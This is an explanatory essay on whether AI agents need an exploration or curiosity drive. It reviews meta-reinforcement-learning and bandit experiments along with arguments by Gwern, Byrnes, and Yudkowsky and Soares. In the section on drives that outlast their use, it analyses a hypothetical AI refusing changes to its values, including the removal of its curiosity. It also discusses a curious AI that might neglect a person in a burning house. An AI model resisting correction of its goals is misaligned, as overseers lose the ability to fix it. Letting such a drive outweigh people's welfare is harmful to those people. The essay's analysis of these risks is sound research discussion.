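Step 1 applies only when part of the world is unknown, and some agents already know almost everything that matters. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which began as a comment on Soares's post, the writer Gwern lists the conditions that make curiosity useful. There must be enough novelty that neither evolution nor training could have prepared the agent for it, but not so much that what it learns is worthless. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough to benefit enough to justify the effort of learning it. If any of these conditions is missing, curiosity adds no reward, and a system that learns from reward won't develop it. Plants, for instance, can't use what they might find out, and they are never curious. Rentschler and Roberts arrived at a similar list for trained networks.

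Animals meet these conditions partly because of how they reproduce. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing, since it can't inherit an adult cat's brain. Gwern imagines a robot cat that wouldn't need to play, because it starts life with a copy of weights trained elsewhere and adjusts to its new body in seconds or minutes. People have also recorded an enormous number of things they tried, including in hundreds of thousands of years' worth of video. A system trained on that record gets the results of human curiosity without repeating the experiments. This is also relevant to Byrnes's bootstrapping issue, since he has in mind a system that starts from nothing.

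Gwern also argues that a population can explore even if none of its members is curious. Take 1,000 robots with the methods from the earlier example, each with only five uses left. A robot needs 14 uses to benefit from trying the new method, so none of them would try it for its own benefit. But suppose each robot draws a hypothesis by posterior sampling and sticks to it. About 100 robots will draw the hypothesis that the new method works and use it straight away. Together they lose 100 × 0.5 = 50 on average. If the robots share the result before anyone's second use, the other 4,000 uses gain 0.04 each, or 160 in total, which leaves the fleet with a net gain of 110.

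Each of those 100 robots sticks rigidly to one course of action and isn't investigating anything. The learning happens in the shared model, which changes after the results come in. The fleet still has to gather information, as step 1 requires, but an observer who studied a single robot would see no exploration. The arrangement also depends on somebody updating the shared model. If nobody does, the 100 robots have taken a large risk and the rest of the fleet learns nothing from it.

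### When the calculation is too large

The example with one untried method takes a line of arithmetic, but most problems are far too big to calculate directly. With ten slot machines of unknown quality, the agent's beliefs depend on how many wins and losses it has seen on each. After at most 100 pulls there are about 3 × 10²² possible tallies, and a direct calculation would need a value for every one. A shortcut exists for some bandits with discounted rewards, but it doesn't work for most problems where actions change the agent's situation. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the exact solution as infeasible to compute even for tiny worlds.

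Real agents have to approximate the best plan. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, built a planner that samples possible worlds from its beliefs and tries out courses of action in each. They proved that its plan approaches the best one as the number of samples grows without limit. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) proposes grouping similar beliefs so that there are fewer to plan for. Exploration bonuses are approximations that need even less computation, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) covers some with proofs of how well they perform.

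This complicates step 4. If a bonus takes little computation and replaces a calculation that nobody can do in full, a capable but limited agent might be better off keeping it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with a simulated bird that hunted worms in a nine-square grid divided into three dead-end corridors. The bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, every move looked equally good and the bird wandered at random.

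Sorg and colleagues then added a second term to the bird's reward that was higher for actions it hadn't taken recently in the same place. For each planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the mixture of the original reward and this term that led the bird to eat the most worms. The extra term helped a great deal at intermediate depths, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning. It no longer helped at a depth of eight, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere. It didn't help at a depth of zero either, because the bird couldn't plan and so couldn't pursue any reward.

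In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could no longer see the worm and kept no record of where it had already looked.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6 |
| Plans far ahead, rewarded only for worms | less than 0.01 |
| Plans far ahead, also rewarded for neglected actions | 75 |
| Keeps track of where the worm might be, no added reward | 115 |

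The best mixture for the third bird weighted neglected actions almost seven times as heavily as worms. But the bird that tracked its own uncertainty did better without a term for neglected actions. This is a direct test of the argument, though in a very small world, and it supports a qualified version of step 4. The drive made up for particular gaps in the agent's planning and memory, and was useless once those gaps were gone.

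Whether an agent has closed these gaps depends on the task. In a grid of nine squares, planning eight steps ahead worked as well as unlimited planning. In a larger grid, the same bird would again plan too few steps ahead, and a taste for variety would probably help it again. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that internal rewards help less as designers gain access to better agents, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular agent has reached the point where they don't help at all.

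A limited agent could also use a rule of thumb without making it a goal. It might look into things it hasn't checked lately because doing so has worked before, and give up the habit when it stops working. Byrnes has this kind of learned habit in mind, which takes much less computation than the full Bayes-adaptive plan. Sorg and colleagues' birds couldn't give up the habit because it was part of their reward.

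### Discoveries nobody could foresee

Another objection to step 2 is that some discoveries are too surprising to include in a calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares raise it themselves with the example of a curious person who digs in an odd-looking patch of ground, though nothing suggests that it matters, and finds buried treasure. A machine that investigated only when it could name the benefit would not have dug there.

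They reply that people already know roughly which oddities are worth investigating. Almost anyone would investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, a discolored patch of ground gets a little attention, and nobody checks each morning that their hand is still attached. Natural selection tuned these instincts on past cases. A different kind of mind could study the same cases, form the general concept of information that proves useful in unforeseen ways, and adopt a policy, such as always checking squawks but checking patches of ground only when that takes little effort.

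Suppose, for example, that an agent has checked 1,000 odd patches, and each check took one unit of effort. It found nothing in 998 of them and something worth 800 units of effort in each of the other two. The average check was therefore worth 1.6 units, more than the effort it took. The agent can see that it should keep checking without knowing what it will find. As its records improve, it can learn which kinds of patch are worth the effort.

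Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that lightning came from an angry Thor, and students today often find the mathematical explanation dull, though it is far more useful. People haven't had time to evolve an enjoyment of the kinds of learning that modern science made valuable.

The reply requires a record of past cases, and someone had to investigate the first ones without it. An agent trained on human writing can use the record left by curious people, but an agent that starts from nothing has to build its own, so it faces the bootstrapping problem again. In a field so new that no past case resembles it, even an agent trained on human writing has to guess how often investigating a surprise will be useful.

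### Would it notice in time?

Even an agent that understands the value of information might fail to seek it at the right moment. Someone who discussed this with Byrnes objected that circumstances change, and that an AI with its curiosity switched off could miss new details that should change its decisions.

Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen, on the grounds that protecting the queen is too important to leave to experience and that a program that learned to do so in some positions might fail to in others. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, plays extremely well without any such drive. It learned what a queen is worth from the results of its games, and it can give one up when that wins. Byrnes added that if a person can see that an AI is failing to update its decisions, a sufficiently smart and self-aware AI will see it too and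 correct for it.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that anything important needs its own drive, but it is weaker as evidence that agents will learn to seek information. A program that throws away its queen usually loses the game, and training can use that loss to correct the mistake. An agent that never tries a better method keeps getting the same acceptable reward, which doesn't reveal the mistake. Rothschild's seller, for example, settled on the less profitable price and could not have discovered this from his accounts.

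Training can supply the missing signal if it includes many tasks in which agents that explore first earn more reward. The learned policy may then explore new tasks without a bonus. But training still has to find those better outcomes, and without a designed exploration bonus it may never reach a policy good enough to explore this way. *Emergent Exploration* distinguishes the designed bonus, which is part of the training process, from emergent exploration, which is a behavior of the trained policy.

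### Drives that outlast their use

An agent that no longer needs its curiosity drive may still have one. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, unless developers make quite a big effort to avoid it. The commenter grants that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but argues that curiosity is a very effective extra reward while a system is still becoming superintelligent. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that the drive is dispensable later, but someone would still have to remove it, which may take more than setting the bonus to zero.

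Animals show how a useful behaviour can become an end in itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Two findings count against psychologists' earlier suggestion that animals explore only because exploring has led to food in the past. When an animal likes something because it predicts food, the liking fades once the food stops coming, but the appeal of exploring doesn't fade in this way. Children also explore too soon after birth to have learned it from rewards.

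Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that animals evolved a motive to explore because exploring helped them survive and reproduce. Training a network with an exploration bonus might similarly select for exploration until the network pursues it for its own sake. The parallel is loose, because every animal is born ignorant and so benefits from having the drive, whereas an AI developer can copy a network that has already been trained. Still, the animal experiments suggest a way to test a trained agent. If it keeps investigating long after this has stopped being useful, and it has had every chance to learn that, it probably isn't investigating as a means to something else.

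Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though they think these probably wouldn't look much like human curiosity. They also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation, because it would get more of whatever else it wants if it didn't waste resources on useless puzzles.

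That depends on how the AI regards the drive. Elsewhere on the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It refuses a change that would make it want happiness instead, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that values discovery as an end should refuse to have that value removed, because the change would lead to fewer discoveries. An AI would replace its curiosity with a calculation only if other goals mattered more to it, or if it had regarded curiosity as a tool all along. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say that the pressure towards efficiency applies if the AI doesn't already prefer the emotional way of doing things. So steps 1 to 3 may well be right about what a capable agent needs, but they don't settle what a trained agent will want.

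### Why someone might want the drive gone

Byrnes cares about removing the drive because it could compete with an AI's concern for people, a reason that has little to do with performance. He imagines being in a burning house when an AI could save him. If the AI cares about his welfare but is also curious for its own sake, it may be torn between rescuing him and finding out what people say and do when they are on fire. An AI that wanted only to help him would have no motive to stand and watch, but it would still look for information. It would consider unusual plans and check which way out was clear, because those things make a rescue more likely.

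A milder version of this conflict appears in an experiment by Lidayan and colleagues. They gave a learning agent 100 levers, only one of which produced any reward. One version of the agent also got a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls. It found the right lever but kept leaving it to pull others, because mixing its pulls earned more reward and bonus combined than pulling only the right lever. As a result, it earned less of the reward the designers cared about. More training wouldn't have helped, since the agent was already doing what its combined reward favoured.

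Another version got a bonus based on how many different levers it had tried. That number never falls and can't exceed 100, so the bonus gave the agent no lasting reason to leave the right lever. This agent tried more levers than one without a bonus, then settled on the right one. Lidayan and colleagues prove a more general result for bonuses based on a quantity that never falls and has an upper limit. After enough training, any policy that does best with the bonus is also within any chosen margin of the best policy without it.

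## Exploration learned in training and carried out with frozen weights

Few agents can calculate the value of information directly, but training can largely replace that calculation. An agent trained on many different tasks and rewarded only for its results can learn a general strategy for exploring new ones. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. The strategy stays in the weights after designers freeze them, and the agent can follow it without added noise or an exploration bonus.

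### How training builds the strategy

Suppose the dining program trains on simulated cities before it moves to a real one. Training repeats four steps:

1. The designers draw a city at random, with restaurants the program has never seen.
2. The program chooses dinner there for 30 evenings. Its weights don't change during the stay, but it can read a diary of where it has eaten and how it rated each meal.
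3. The training algorithm adds up the 30 ratings and adjusts the weights so that choices that led to a high total become more likely.
4. The designers erase the diary and draw another city.

A program that settles on the first tolerable restaurant will get 30 tolerable dinners. One that tries several places in the first week loses a few points that week but usually makes them up over the next three. Training favours trying several places because it produces higher totals, even though the reward includes nothing for novelty. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as an implicit need to explore a new task as fast as possible.

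In a real city, the frozen program will still try several restaurants first, because training has shaped its weights so that an empty diary leads to a visit somewhere new. As the diary fills, the same weights lead to return visits. In the ideal case, this behaviour matches the Bayes-adaptive plan without the program having to work the plan out.

Two groups published experiments of this kind in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. They kept the hidden state while the task stayed the same and cleared it when the task changed, so it served as the network's memory of the current task. On bandits with five arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a rule that is optimal for bandits with discounted rewards,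 and 78.0 for a tuned version of UCB1.

With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell behind the Gittins index, earning 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but training on reward had not produced it.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave a network an eleven-armed bandit problem in which it had to sacrifice immediate reward for information. Nine arms give a reward of 1 and one gives 5, and the arm that gives 5 changes from task to task. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm gives 5. On the first of five pulls, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average, while a guess among the other ten gives 1.4. But an agent that pulls the eleventh arm first can then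 collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that searches the other ten arms until it finds the best one averages only 11.

With its weights frozen, the trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then pulled the best arm every time. The designers had used an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, but had reduced it to zero by the end of training. In their experiments with simpler bandits, the network did no better than chance when its inputs no longer included the reward it had received, so it needed a record of its results as well as the right weights.

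### Language agents that learn from failed attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the same method to a language model with four billion weights, training it on games and a simulated shopping site. The model gets up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it writes a note on what went wrong, which goes into its context for the next attempt. During training, actions in the first attempt also get credit for reward in later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The weights don't change during testing.

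The comparison model had the same number of practice attempts in training, but each attempt was independent and got credit only for its own reward.

| Task | Ordinary training: solved on first attempt | Ordinary training: solved within three | Meta-reinforcement learning: solved on first attempt | Meta-reinforcement learning: solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
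| Shopping site | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |

On Minesweeper and the shopping site, the model trained across attempts did worse at first and much better later, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success for information. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the whole board is visible, so the gain there probably comes from learning from mistakes. The untrained model made the most varied attempts and solved the fewest tasks, which is further evidence that variety alone isn't useful exploration.

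Some of the benefit carried over to new kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues trained models on household tasks in a text-based simulation but left out two categories. In those categories, the model trained across attempts completed 81% and 50% of the tasks, compared with 58% and 36% after ordinary training.

*METTA* (2026) used simulated mazes with rare rewards to test an agent with a long memory of earlier episodes (individual runs at the task). The agent covered more of the maze than earlier meta-reinforcement learning agents and repeated less of its route from one episode to the next.

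### A purely greedy objective

Rentschler and Roberts asked whether exploration could emerge when the training objective includes no incentive to explore. They proposed three conditions for this: tasks that repeat, a memory of past results, and training that credits an action for rewards in later episodes. They fine-tuned a Llama language model with three billion weights to predict the value of each available action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. At test time, the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted value.

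One task was a bandit with three arms. After each episode there was a 1 in 30 chance that new arms would replace the old ones. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earns a reward of 1/t. Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and the best possible play gets 1. On the bandit, the agent scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling and 0.499 for ε-greedy.

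They then weakened the three conditions one at a time.

| Version | Three-armed bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks last 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Tasks last 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Tasks last 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| New task every episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
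| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | no appreciable fall | 0.408 |

Memory mattered more in the gridworld because each episode there takes up more tokens. In one closely examined gridworld, the agent wandered widely in the first three episodes and later kept mostly to a path to the goal. But it was unreliable. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found one early by luck and stopped exploring. It also wasted time walking into walls. The paper reports the gridworld improvement over random play as 55.2% of the possible gain in its text, but as 0.670 in its tables.

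Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when tasks don't repeat or memory is too short, but the scores don't quite establish this. Random play scores 0, so an agent that scores near 0 gained nothing from exploring but may still have been trying different arms. When every episode brought a new bandit, Thompson sampling, which certainly explores, also scored slightly below 0. Finding out whether the agent had stopped exploring would require counting its choices.

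### Thompson sampling without the sampling

It is harder to explain why the bandit agent did about as well when it was trained without credit for later episodes, since this training gave it no reason to give up immediate reward for information. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it was doing something close to Thompson sampling.

On a bandit, a Thompson sampler draws a plausible value for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Suppose arm A has given a reward of 1 three times and 0 once, and the agent has never tried arm B. If the agent began by treating every reward probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimates are now 2/3 for A and 1/2 for B. A greedy agent would pull A. A Thompson sampler pulls B one time in three, because B's draw is higher that often. If B fails on its first pull, the chance of pulling it again drops to one in seven, and after a second failure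 to one in fourteen. Exploration fades without a preset schedule as the agent becomes surer which arm is better.

A network trained to predict rewards normally learns the average reward, which would make the agent greedy. But a language model's predictions also depend on irrelevant details of a long context. If those details push each prediction up or down by about as much as the agent's uncertainty warrants, choosing the action with the highest prediction works like drawing a random estimate for each action and choosing the highest. Rentschler and Roberts call this "pseudo-Thompson sampling". As evidence, they ran the agent many times on the same bandit with different random histories in its context. Its choices varied a lot between runs at first and less as it gained experience. They say they have no theoretical account of the mechanism.

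There may be a simpler explanation. Duan and colleagues also tested a greedy rule that assumes at the start that each arm has succeeded once and failed once. An untried arm then has an estimate of 1/2, and an arm that fails on its first pull drops to 1/3, so the agent tries another. With five arms, this rule earned 6.6 over 10 pulls, compared with 5.7 for Thompson sampling. The two were nearly equal over 100 pulls, and Thompson sampling was clearly better only over 500. A network that has learned sensible averages could therefore do well on a short bandit just by leaving arms that pay less than expected. Its choices would also vary between runs at first, when the arms look equally good and small differences in context can determine which one it picks.

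Neither mechanism works as well in the gridworld, where the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 when training gave no credit for later episodes. A single pull of a bandit arm gives the agent information at once, but finding a distant goal may take several moves that bring neither reward nor information. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) calls this "deep exploration" and argues that it requires planning over several steps. Training that gives credit for later episodes can teach the agent to make those moves.

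### Who explored first

Rentschler and Roberts removed exploration from the objective, but their training data still came from random actions. Before each test, they also filled the agent's context with the results of random actions. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to explore from a greedy objective when something else supplies varied experience. It leaves open whether a greedy agent that gathered its own data would also learn to explore.

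There is good reason to doubt that it would. The untried method from the last section has a 0.1 chance of giving a reward of 1, while the usual method gives 0.6. With 20 uses left, a trial loses 0.5 on average and gains 0.76 later, provided the agent always uses the new method once it has seen it work. Early in training, an agent may do so only half the time. The later gain is then 0.38, less than the trial loses, so training teaches the agent to avoid trials. The agent then no longer gets the experience from which it could learn to use a good discovery. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.

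Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, showed that training an agent to explore can stall permanently. They used bandits where the first arm always gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. An agent trained with the method of Duan and colleagues learned to stay with the first arm, and longer training didn't help. It earned a reward of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling and 116.8 for UCB1.

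In two navigation tasks, HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus early in training and then reduces it to zero, did little better than methods without a bonus. A bonus helps when rewards are hard to find, but in these tasks the agent learned from the ordinary reward not to explore.

Norman and Clune's solution was to train two policies. The first is trained to maximize reward in a single episode, using whatever earlier episodes have revealed. The second gets no reward from its own episodes and is trained to improve the first policy's next episode. After training, the designers test how many exploratory episodes to run before switching permanently to the first policy. This combination scored 127.7 on the bandit. The second policy has a built-in incentive to explore, but only for information the first can use.

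Jiang and colleagues' language agents trained on their own attempts and still learned to explore. They may have avoided the trap because, unlike a network with random initial weights, they began as language models that could already make some use of their context.

### A strategy fitted to its training

Training also determines which tasks the strategy suits. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose payoff probabilities always added up to 1. An agent can then learn about both arms by pulling one, because an arm that pays 60% of the time must be the better of the two. These networks did better than networks trained on unrelated arms when tested on such pairs, and worse when tested on unrelated arms. If one arm pays 60% of the time and the other 90%, an agent that relies on the old rule can stay with the worse arm and see no sign of a problem.

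Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on the length of the task. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained networks on two arms, one of which always pays 0. The other arm's average payoff varies from task to task around a mean of −1, so it is usually worse but sometimes better. Suppose a single pull revealed that average exactly. If the averages have a standard deviation of 2, the first pull loses 1 on average but adds about 0.4 to the expected payoff of each later pull, so it is worth making when the agent has at least four pulls in all. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the gain is only about 0.004 per later pull, and the agent would need about 237 pulls in all.

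Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best strategy for many combinations of task length, noise and variation between tasks, and trained separate networks for each. The networks largely matched the calculated strategies. They tried the uncertain arm and then settled on one arm when exploring was worthwhile, but otherwise never tried the uncertain arm, even in tasks where it was better. The change from exploring to not exploring was abrupt. Near the boundary, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into two groups, one that explored and one that didn't.

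A network trained for one task length did worse when the test was longer or shorter. In a grid with a small reward nearby and larger ones further off, networks trained on short tasks kept collecting the small reward even when they had plenty of time to look for a better one. So a designer who trains a robot on short tasks to make it adapt quickly may get one that doesn't explore enough.

### Does a stored strategy count as a drive?

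A designer might look for an exploration drive in the training objective, the software that runs the deployed agent, or the agent's behaviour, and these experiments separate the three. Rentschler and Roberts' agent explored even though it had no exploration bonus in training and no added noise at test time.

In *Remember to be Curious* (2026), a simulated drone learned to move through scanned buildings with curiosity as its only reward. It earned more when a view differed from what a 3D model of the building predicted. The designers made 20% of its actions random at first and later reduced that share to zero. At test time the drone had no 3D model and no reward, but it still looked for doorways in unfamiliar buildings and went back to junctions to take the other branch. Its weights retained the tendency to explore that the reward had produced. After 1,024 steps it had seen about 75% of the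 surfaces it could reach.

Both agents have a tendency to explore stored in their weights, but this doesn't show that they have an exploration drive, because the weights also store the tendency to go back to a good restaurant and everything else the agents do. A better test, based on the last evening in town, is to remove any further use for the information while leaving the agent's uncertainty unchanged, and see whether it stops exploring.

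The bandit with the informative arm would suit this test well. With two pulls left, an agent that doesn't know the best arm should pull the informative one, because that earns 5.55 on average, compared with 3.2 from guessing. With one pull left, it should guess, because a guess pays 1.4 on average and the informative arm pays 0.55. An agent that still pulls the informative arm is giving up reward for information it can't use.

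Thompson sampling fails this test. On the last pull it still tries the unfamiliar arm B one time in three, the same rate as with a thousand pulls left. It stops exploring once it has identified the better arm, but its exploration doesn't depend on whether any pulls remain in which to use that information. If Rentschler and Roberts are right about pseudo-Thompson sampling, their agent trained without credit for later episodes has a weak drive of this kind, although nobody built one in. Their setup can't confirm this, because each bandit has the same chance of ending after every episode, so the agent has no way to tell which episode is the last.

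Nishimori and colleagues' objective, which scores a policy by its best result in a fixed number of tries, passes a version of the test. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent believes the first arm has a 75% chance of being the one with the reward. With one try, the best policy always picks the first arm. With two, it picks the first arm with 75% probability on each try, which raises the chance of at least one success from 75% to about 81%. Once the agent knows which arm gives the reward, the best policy always picks that arm, however many tries it has.

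Lange and Sprekeler provide the best experimental evidence. When a task was too short for the information gained by exploring to be useful, training produced networks that didn't explore. In the grid, a single trained network also switched to the small reward nearby when it had too little time left to get back to the large one. It could do this because its input included a clock.

Their results also show how the test could mislead. A network trained only on long tasks may explore too much in a short one because it has never trained on a task that ends so soon. A fair test needs an agent that has trained on tasks of many lengths and can tell how much time is left. If such an agent keeps exploring to the end, it probably isn't exploring as a means to reward. If an agent without that training keeps exploring, the cause may be a habit that no longer fits. Since its weights are frozen, it can't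 unlearn the habit and will behave much as if it had an exploration drive.

Training on many tasks can also produce a useful exploration drive. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a system that learns a reward function, rather than a policy, across many agents' lifetimes. New agents then start from random weights and learn from that reward. When exploring helped to solve the tasks, the learned reward encouraged agents to seek information. Like newborn animals, these agents start out ignorant, so a reward for exploring is useful to them from the beginning.

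## Why a finished policy may still have to try things in unfamiliar situations

Meta-reinforcement learning gives an agent training tasks in which exploring earns reward. Many other agents practise on a fixed set of situations until they know the best action in each, and by then exploring would only slow them down. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a policy trained this way can be optimal in every training situation and still do badly in new situations of the same kind.

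They illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters. It trains in a few zoos and then works in a new one. It can look through the window of each habitat, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo, even though this was the worse method in every training zoo.

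The map contains the answer, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one. More practice in the same zoos wouldn't help, because the robot already succeeds there every time.

The robot could do better still by using both methods. Suppose half of the new maps look much like the training maps, and the robot reads 99% of those correctly but only 61% of the rest. If it follows the familiar-looking maps and looks through the windows otherwise, it will find the otters 97% of the time. To do this, it has to recognise when it is unsure.

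### Not knowing which world it is in

Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that can't observe everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. After training, many possible worlds are consistent with what the agent has seen. In an epistemic POMDP, one of these worlds is drawn at random, according to how probable each is given the training data, and the agent acts in it for one episode without being told which it is. The best policy earns the most reward on average over such draws.

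In symbols, let D be the training data, M a possible world, and J(π, M) the total reward that policy π can expect in M. The agent should maximise

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J(π, M),

where the sum is over all possible worlds. The full state at any moment is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s, its situation within the world. M stays the same until the episode ends. Ghosh and colleagues prove that J(π) is exactly the reward to expect at test time, provided that the beliefs the agent started with were accurate. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) describes the epistemic POMDP as an instance of the Bayes-adaptive problem that puts the focus on performance at test time.

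If a single policy is best in every possible world, the agent can follow it and ignore the uncertainty. Being best in nearly every world isn't enough. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of the possible worlds and −200 in the rest, while the alternative always gives 0. Always taking the first action is the best policy in 99% of worlds, but it loses 1.01 per step on average, twice as much as choosing between the two at random.

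The best policy may even use an action that is not the best one in any possible world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and three actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, the second gives −2 in A and 1 in B, and the third always gives 0. An agent without memory should always choose the third, because the others each average −0.5. An agent that remembers its rewards can do better if it has at least two steps. It can try the first action once to find out which world it is in, and then get a reward of 1 on every later step.

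### Ten guesses at a label

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument with small pictures of clothing from ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses. It loses one point for each wrong guess. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns how much each action is worth. They also gave it the result of every possible guess on every training picture, so too little exploration during training could not explain a failure.

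On new pictures, the agent either got the label right on its first guess or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses, because its input was the picture, which didn't change between guesses. Two variants performed just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

In a smaller case, an agent has ten guesses at which of four labels is correct, and the labels have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. An agent that repeats its first guess has a 0.2 probability of being wrong all ten times, so it averages 2 wrong guesses. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely, ruling out each wrong one, averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.35.

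| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 2.00 |
| Same, but pick at random one time in ten | 1.81 |
| Pick at random each time, with probability proportional to √p | 1.55 |
| Most likely label first, then pick at random | 0.75 |
| Eliminate labels in order of probability | 0.35 |

The √p rule comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who show that it is optimal for an agent with no memory and unlimited guesses. Here it picks the most likely label 54% of the time. Its loss is still more than four times that of elimination, which only requires the agent to remember what it has already tried. None of these rules changes any weights.

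Elimination doesn't sacrifice any reward to gain information, since each guess is the most likely remaining label. The experiment therefore shows that a finished policy has to respond to its own failures. The robot at the windows also has to act to find something out.

### Noise in the wrong places

Adding noise to 10% of the guesses lowers the loss only from 2 to 1.81. Noise can do much worse when success takes several correct actions in a row. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns whose goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. If the agent ends anywhere else, it starts again from the top. An agent that always goes left never succeeds if the goal is on the right.

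A good policy without memory picks a side at random on the first turn and keeps to that side all the way down, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If the agent also makes the wrong turn 10% of the time at every later level, that chance falls to 19% in a ten-level tree and 0.3% in a fifty-level tree. The agent should choose randomly only at the one turn where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues prove that noise that ignores the agent's uncertainty can be almost as bad as acting at random.

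### Exploring when the policies disagree

An agent can't list every possible world, so it needs a practical sign that it is uncertain, such as disagreement between several policies trained for the same task. Ghosh and colleagues used this sign in LEEP, an algorithm that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from the combined policy. They tested it on four of the 16 video games in Procgen, where a program generates new levels. On new levels, LEEP did better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in three games and equally well in the fourth. When they trained PPO on only 50 mazes, its score on new mazes fell during training and finished below that of an untrained policy.

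In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into an algorithm called ExpGen. They trained ten policies to earn the game's reward and an eleventh only to explore. The exploration policy's reward at each step depended on how different the screen looked from earlier screens in the same episode. In Maze, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, this policy learned to visit every place it could reach. It also learned to avoid the cheese, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the reward for exploring.

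At test time, the agent follows the reward-seeking policies if enough of them agree on an action. The threshold is six out of ten in Maze and eight out of ten in Heist, a game about collecting keys to open locks. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a short, random number of steps, in the hope of reaching a place where the other policies agree again. The number is random because the agent could otherwise move back and forth between two squares forever.

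| Algorithm | Maze, score on new levels | Heist, score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| LEEP | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| ExpGen | 8.3 | 7.4 |

After training on 200 levels of each game, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels. On the training mazes, PPO scored 9.1 out of 10 and ExpGen scored 9.6, so most of ExpGen's advantage in mazes appeared in unfamiliar levels.

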